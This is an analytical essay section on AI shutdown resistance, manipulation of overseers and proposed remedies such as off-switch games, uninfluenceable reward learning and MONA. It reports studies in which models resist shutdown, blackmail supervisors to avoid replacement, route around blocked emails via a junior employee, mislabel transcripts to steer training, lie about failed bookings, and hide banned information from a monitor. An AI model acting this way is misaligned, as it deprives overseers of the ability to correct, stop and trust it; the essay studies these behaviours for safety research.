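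In a 2025 follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, which seemed confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, and that it should shut down by running the command again, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini, even when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. All three models also complied every time when they were told to shut down after submitting their answers.

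These results are evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but they are compatible with the maximising model, in which shutdown matters only as an obstacle to a goal. An AI that only wants to finish some maths problems has no reason to resist shutdown once it has handed them in. The clearer instructions may have changed the goal from finishing the problems to finishing them unless someone orders a shutdown. That is reassuring only if developers can always change the goal with a sentence or two, which would require them to foresee each conflict. Grok 4's results also show that sensible wording can fail.

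One maths task also reveals little about other kinds of work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns any recorded session of an AI agent into a shutdown test by cutting the recording at some point, inserting a request to stop, and seeing how a model responds. Agents read a lot of text from strangers, and a request to stop could be an attacker's trick, so the models could check whether each request carried the operator's digital signature. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six different requests and ten interruption points per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

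The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix software bugs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where they work through a command line. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with AI. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting. The table shows the main reasons the models gave, as percentages of the responses that failed to comply.

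| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| No stated reason | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but some of these responses look like the pursuit of a goal. After a warning that it had almost used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine, although these cases make up less than 1% of all the tests in that setting. In all three settings, models resisted least when they were told that the team had cancelled the task. Expected utility maximisation predicts this too, since a maximiser would no longer gain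 anything by finishing.

Other failures look more like confusion. On SWE-chat, a further 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Doubt about who sent the request seems to have mattered even more. In a version of the test without signatures, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Models that stopped readily in that version were also easy to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in files.

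As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

### Putting pressure on people

In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models a chance to influence the person who could stop them. In the scenario Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Simon Willison quotes the study's finding that models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets, when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero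 for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but an AI can have the same incentive for both. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that, in one variation, models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have the same goals. This is harder to explain by that incentive, because a maximiser that cares only about results should be indifferent to such a replacement unless it doubts that the replacement would do the job as well.

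Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's technical report on the same research, attribute the behaviour to gaps in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without the tools an agent uses. The researchers think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training one model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

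Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on situations so close to the tests can improve the test results without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

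Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for subtler failures in newer models. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was overstating a safety result. It told managers, who told it to drop the issue. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, told her that researchers elsewhere were relying on the false result, and helped her word a question to them so it would look routine.

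The model also warned her that she might lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Lynch and colleagues read its reasoning as real moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation. Still, this is an example of an AI turning to a person when it no longer has more direct options. Lynch and colleagues have no estimate of how often this happens, and they deliberately searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave.

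Their experiment on false labels is more informative, because it changed only what the instructions said developers would do with the labels. Models graded 18 transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse. In the other, they would train future models against whatever the grader labelled "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first version and 3.3% of the time in the second.

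So the label depended on what the model expected it to lead to. When the researchers added an option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time in the first version. The derivation of the incentive to manipulate predicts this behaviour, since giving a false label is a way to change what the developers do by misleading them. The model seems to have been trying to protect refusals it thought were right, rather than to gain anything for itself. In the first version, without the option to decline, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but the researchers had picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

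### Training on people's approval

In those experiments, the reason to mislead or pressure someone came from the scenario. Training can also create such a reason, as Williams and Carroll showed in 2024 when they rewarded a small Llama model for pleasing simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they gave bad feedback if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

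Mixing in safety training did little to stop the model's manipulation, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other AI models to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes the model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, each in two ways, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misdescribing a product, and found increases in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. After training, one version of Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests against the untrained model, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But models could succeed without spreading more disinformation,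 since Llama's posts also became more popular while the share containing it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Simulated audiences may be easier to exploit than real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's influence on real people varied by country. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may miss manipulation that works in another.

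None of these training results shows that a model plans its manipulation. When training has rewarded a model for reporting that a booking succeeded, the model may repeat that report out of habit, without predicting how the user will react.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model that resists shutdown or misleads someone may be pursuing a goal, but there are at least four other explanations. The explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them.

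| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of a goal | The behaviour changes with what the AI stands to gain, and takes new forms when old ones stop working |
| A habit of completing tasks or pleasing people | The behaviour continues when it no longer achieves anything |
| Unclear instructions | The behaviour stops once the order and its source are clear |
| Role-play | The behaviour depends on the AI's name or on how much the scenario resembles fiction |
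| Awareness of being tested | The behaviour changes when the AI stops suspecting a test |

Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown, but they don't explain why some models confirmed a request and then carried on. They also don't easily explain why Claude's labels changed when the stated consequence changed.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether harmful choices depend on what is at stake. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, 252 choices between doing something harmful and losing a goal. They also had it compare goals with each other and harms with each other, and used the results to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A simple formula that weighed these scores against each other explained 56% of the variation in choices not used to fit it. An agent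 that weighs utilities would produce a pattern like this.

But the model's behaviour also changed with details that shouldn't matter to a maximiser. In the same situation, it chose the harmful action in 48% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to pick a tool. It acted harmfully in 45% of runs when the researchers described the situation directly, but in only 3% when it had to work out the facts from a mailbox. In 84% of the mailbox runs, it neither took the harmful action nor refused. The low rate may therefore reflect limited ability more than good behaviour, in which case a more capable model could act harmfully more often.

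Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that, in tests by Google DeepMind, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompts did not emphasise the model's goal. The researchers said companies hardly ever use such emphatic prompts. But a team including Dawn Song at Berkeley did not use them either, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI after positive interactions with it. Neither a habit of finishing tasks nor an ambiguous order explains this very well.

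Awareness of being tested is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it could push behaviour in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that it might also misbehave because it expects safety researchers to find that interesting. They found that models told they were talking to real users still judged the conversation to be a test 15% to 55% of the time. They also looked inside a model for signs of a wish to please researchers and of deliberate scheming, and concluded that current methods can't distinguish the two.

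In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, and suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. A model that never blackmails in a test may therefore still do so in use. These results are also evidence against the idea that models misbehave to please researchers, since they should then misbehave more when they suspect a test. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly undermined an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, was also the model that most often remarked that it might be in a test.

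More realistic tests would help. Biyani and colleagues had other AI models rate how much their transcripts looked like tests. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 out of 1, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Transcripts from the other two collections scored about 0.95 and 0.98.

The experiment most relevant to manipulation would give an agent some influence over whether anyone asks it to stop, as Biyani and colleagues recommend. It could write progress reports for an operator who will decide whether to shut it down, with clear instructions to include all bad news. In half the runs, a shutdown would end the project, and in the other half, the agent would know that another system would finish the work equally well. If the agent left out bad news mainly when a shutdown would end the project, that would be good evidence that it was misleading the operator to protect its goal. If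 it did so equally often in both halves, a habit of making its work look good would be a better explanation.

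## Making the AI uncertain about what its principal wants

The AI that misled its manager was certain of its plan's utility, so her veto could only be an obstacle. Suppose instead that the AI has the same utility function as the manager but is unsure what she values. Her veto is then evidence that the plan is bad for her, and so bad by the AI's standard too. This AI still maximises expected utility, but it has a reason to want her honest judgement.

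### The off-switch game

Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a person and an AI receive the same payoff but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) list three principles behind these games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

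Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead when U is positive and not when U is negative, so deferring is worth

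E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average therefore can't be below max(E[U], 0), the value of the robot's best alternative to deferring. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

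With the same numbers, this AI would do worse by manipulating her. If it hid the bad news and she approved every time, asking her would be worth only 2, the same as ignoring her. This AI would therefore lose by interfering with its off-switch, whereas utility indifference at best leaves an AI with nothing to gain from interfering. But this AI benefits from asking her only because her decision depends on U. If lightning might switch it off regardless of U, it would do better to install a lightning rod.

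### A judge who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is worth +10 with probability p, where p is at least a half, and −10 otherwise, the AI defers only while e is below 1 − p. In other words, it defers only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. An AI that is 99% sure of itself will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

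Sometimes an AI should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off-switch. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

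Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is unsure and she is discerning, and less when it is confident and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

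Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that makes it readier to defer but less effective, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be little use.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small error rate can be enough to stop an AI deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answered correctly, she would approve the booking 90% of the time, and it would then be worth 45 on average, so asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob could get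 a wrong answer because Alice lies, deceives herself about what she wants, or is misheard. Once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

That threshold is so low because Rob has little to gain by asking. When a mistake could be disastrous, an AI should tolerate much more human error. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 4.9 on average, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the AI defers if e is less than about a third. But it defers only if it recognises that the disaster is possible.

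Neth's deeper objection is that the AI's initial beliefs about people's preferences may be as hard to get right as a full description of those preferences. The approach was attractive because nobody knows how to write such a description, and an AI that always deferred to people wouldn't need one. But if people can err, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs. Teaching it that people never give misleading answers would make it bad at any task that requires understanding people.

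Neth also points out that deferring isn't the same as learning. At an error rate of 2%, Rob doesn't object to hearing Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. An AI could therefore consult people constantly and still ignore their answers.

### Learning from imperfect choices

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the robot's beliefs about U as given. Benavoli and colleagues instead model how an AI forms them. In their model, a person first tells the AI some choices she has made, such as which of two risottos she prefers when they differ only in the amount of butter. The AI estimates her utility function from these choices and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

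If the principal never makes mistakes and the AI is uncertain about her utility function, deferring to her is always best. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the AI treats its estimate of her utility function as certain, deferring is never best. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how error-prone she is and how uncertain the AI is. An AI therefore has to be uncertain to defer to a fallible person, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

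In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices, an AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as many neural networks. If asking takes time or effort, an AI that is certain of its principal's preferences won't defer even to a principal who never makes mistakes, because it would spend that time or effort on an answer it already has.

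People with incomplete preferences cause a further difficulty. Companies train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, usually without letting them say that they can't choose. Someone like Jane, the electrician, who can't choose between singing and going into space, might pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that such a person will look error-prone to the AI, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting people leave such pairs unranked.

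Benavoli and colleagues represent conflicting preferences with several utility functions, for instance one for taste and one for health. One option beats another only if it is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. If the person makes no mistakes and the AI is uncertain, no other option beats deferring to the person. But when deferring is better by some utility functions and worse by others, the AI has no rule for choosing it.

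### Private information on both sides

Even a person who never reasons badly may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is written in a legacy or modern style. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

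| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which kind of code it has. The average value of running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The AI does better to run legacy code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and to ask only about modern code, which might crash her computer. This is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most that any pair of strategies can achieve.

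Always deferring is among the best strategies for an AI that knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. The AI never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. Garber and colleagues show that, counterintuitively, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

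Bypassing the person in the file example is in her interest, and she would presumably agree to the arrangement beforehand. A more worrying finding, from earlier research that Garber and colleagues cite, is that assistance games can give an AI a reason to tamper with what a person observes, even though the two have the same payoff. The AI might manipulate her for what it estimates to be her own benefit, for example by hiding a harmless warning that would lead her to stop a useful program.

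An AI may also stay silent because speaking up wouldn't change the human's decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Taking it is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but its operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. On her estimate, going ahead is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked her. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf may collapse.

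If she and the robot both understood that it asks *only* when it knows of a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the robot. Developers could set up that convention in advance. *The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a different approach to repeated decisions about whether to ask. The AI's reason to defer comes from the rewards it has learned to expect, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the person wants.

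### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards this as a basic flaw in the approach. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why.

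Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one, and believes that people know which. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off-switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third. A compromise between those two would be worth 40 under either function. If the AI shut down, people would pursue the right one themselves and achieve 60. Given only these two options, it would shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which function was right, and then achieve 100. A maximiser would choose this third option while still uncertain, because it can foresee that it will learn which function is right.

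The AI is willing to shut down only because it believes that people's actions reflect the right utility function. If they do, it can learn that function by watching people. Developers might try to make it believe that it can't, but that belief would conflict with its reason for shutting down.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI ends up believing. If it would correctly learn what people want, resisting shutdown would leave them with 100 instead of 60. Arbital accepts this, but says that nobody knows how to specify initial beliefs that would reliably lead to the right answer. Uncertainty protects people only from mistakes that the AI considers possible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It would take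 advice about the colour but dismiss objections to the paperclips, because its beliefs rule out the possibility that making them is a mistake.

An AI that is certain of its goal might still value oversight if it expects people to catch errors in how it pursues that goal. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines an AI that has the correct goal, everyone's welfare, but doesn't expect people to catch such errors. It has no reason to get rid of people, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few who can overrule it. If it serves a billion people and ten of them oversee it, manipulating those ten barely lowers total welfare, whereas preventing a veto might raise it a lot. Clark notes that the calculation changes if being subject to an unaccountable AI is itself bad for everyone, or if the AI's goal forbids such manipulation outright.

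### Influencing what the AI learns

So far, we have assumed that the person's utility function is fixed and that the AI can only discover it. In practice, an AI may adopt whatever a person tells it as its goal. If its actions affect what she says, it can gain by steering her towards asking for something easy to achieve.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. This learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the agent's behaviour can change which goal it should expect to end up with, on average.

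Now suppose the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career. Asking either reveals the same fact, so the choice of parent makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, if h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a way the world might be, the probability that R is the right reward function must be

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

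where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The agent's actions can change what it knows about the world, but not which goal is right in a given world.

Preventing rigging isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

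Riggable learning can even make an agent worse off by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career the child pursues, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. An agent may also avoid learning. In a simple simulation, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that had to collect either money or a stethoscope, depending on what a parent told it. When both parents would have said "doctor", it collected the money without asking. Until it asked, its reward was an average of the two possibilities, so the money earned it about half the full reward.

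Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose developers tell an AI to pursue whatever goal they will write down and seal in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they *would have* written if they had never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

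This has a serious drawback for people who want to correct an AI after starting it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that lets people change the AI's goal while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, developers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

### People whose preferences change

People's preferences also genuinely change, and an AI can help change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans for three or more recommendations, because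 the total is then positive. By the end he really does like what it shows him, so the system can do this without misreading his preferences.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would remove this incentive, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would try to keep him one. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the outset might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

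We can't tell from the ratings alone which of Bob's preferences should count. The ratings could be the same if the system were encouraging him to take up exercise that he disliked at first and later valued, and many people would approve of that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should maximise when preferences change. Some rewarded influence that people would probably object to, while others were so cautious that in many situations the AI could only do nothing. Making the AI plan over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but can introduce others.

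## Objectives that give no credit for influencing the principal

An AI that is unsure what its manager values has a reason to want her honest judgement, but that reason may disappear as it learns. Other proposals change what the AI's utility measures instead of what it believes. The AI still maximises expected utility, but it gains none from changing her mind. Its designers can score each action as if her reaction were fixed, score only the AI's next step, or score the act itself instead of its results.

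### Holding the principal's reaction fixed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if people can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberately trying to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to specify which beliefs an AI should encourage, but they can try to ensure that the AI gains nothing by changing them.

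To do this, they choose a reference action r and work out how the delicate part, Z, would have turned out if the agent had taken it. They then score each possible action a by

E(U with Z set to Zᵣ | a)

The objective gives no credit for the action's effects through Z but still counts all its other effects. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path from the agent's decision through Z to its utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

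In the manager's case, the delicate part is whether she detects an omission in the report and what she decides. If the reference action is the honest report, she approves with probability 0.6, and honesty is worth 76, as before. The misleading report, previously worth 90, is now also worth 76, because the calculation uses the same chance of approval and no chance of detection, so the AI no longer has a reason to mislead her.

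The AI also has no reason to be honest. If the misleading report is quicker to write, and the time saved is worth 1, the AI will send it, and the real manager will approve with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. Designers could hold only her decision fixed and leave the risk of detection in the score. Misleading her would then score 68.4, less than being honest, but an AI that could hide the omission perfectly would again be indifferent between the two reports.

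Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way round. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way. Similarly, an AI that had accidentally given its manager a false impression could go on to exploit that impression.

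The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places, but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. The field experiment on X is some evidence against this, because the algorithmic feed shifted people's views, whether or not posts were chosen for that purpose.

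A simulated recommender shows the same problem. Its users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. When the researchers scored recommenders as if users' preferences had developed without the recommender's influence, users' actual preferences changed more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. But the preferences still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics.

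Working out Zᵣ is also difficult. If an agent acts more than once, engineers can't learn from experiments alone what its actions would have achieved with the delicate part held fixed, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions. They might simulate a trustworthy default policy, use a rule for how opinions usually change, or assume that opinions stay as they are. All three worked about equally well for the simulated recommender, but the researchers knew exactly how its users' preferences changed, and a company doesn't know this about its manager.

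### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can also stop counting rewards before a scheme has time to pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this idea against reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step according to

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

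so a step that prepares a trick gets credit when the trick succeeds. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses

reward now + overseer's approval

The training works as follows:

1. Developers divide the task into steps small enough for someone to judge, such as single turns of a conversation.
2. The AI takes a step.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without checking what it actually leads to.
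4. The training algorithm treats the step as if it were a complete task. It strengthens or weakens the step according to the immediate reward and the approval, and ignores everything the AI earns later.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. The two methods gave the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first.

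In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

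In the other task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model wasn't supposed to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

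The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. MONA taught it to push in only one box, as intended.

These results depend on the approval not being based on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model decide each application from the summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval. The model learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and reward hacking returned even though the training still looked only one step ahead. A company that scored reports by whether a simulated manager approved them could expect the same problem.

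This makes MONA laborious, because someone has to judge each step. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, nearly all the methods it covers for scoring individual steps are designed to avoid human labels. Some existing methods generate the scores from outcomes, which MONA rules out.

### Scoring the act itself

An objective can also ignore results. The construction that makes a twitching robot a perfect maximiser works just as well for useful behaviour. Suppose a company trusts a certain employee to write reports. The AI's utility function can give an act 1 if that employee would do the same in the AI's place, and 0 otherwise. Where the employee would mislead the manager, an honest report scores 1 instead. An AI that chooses each act by this function can satisfy all four axioms. It gains nothing from the manager's approval, since her decision isn't part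 of the score, and nothing from extra money or a disabled off-switch. Marklund and colleagues' result about catastrophe doesn't apply to it either, because that result concerns objectives that score outcomes.

A penalty for lying can give an AI a reason to lie if it covers every lie the AI will ever tell. Suppose an AI loses 30 points of utility for each misleading report it ever sends, and learns that its company is about to retrain it in a way that will lead it to send three. Sending the engineers one misleading report to prevent the retraining would lose the AI 30 points but avoid a loss of 90. To remove this incentive to manipulate people, the objective has to score only the act the AI is choosing now and give it no credit for preventing later lies.

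Agents whose actions are restricted can still be very capable. A chess program chooses only among legal moves and beats every human player, without trying to distract its opponent or hack the scoreboard. Similarly, an AI that cares only about the quality of its code won't necessarily write worse code than one that also wants to control its employer. Companies also have reason to want AI that follows rules, since they may not trust its calculations about when breaking a rule would be for the best, just as they may not trust a new employee's.

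But no rulebook defines every misleading report the way the rules of chess define every legal move. Feedback can also be slow. A trading firm can measure its profits every day, but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. The firm could train one AI to make profits and then train a second to copy the first except where the first breaks a rule. That might double the cost of training, and the firm would have to build the more dangerous AI first.

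### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Someone has to decide which kinds of influence should earn no credit. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to win users' loyalty through good recommendations. This seems reasonable unless the feed wins loyalty by being addictive. They call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

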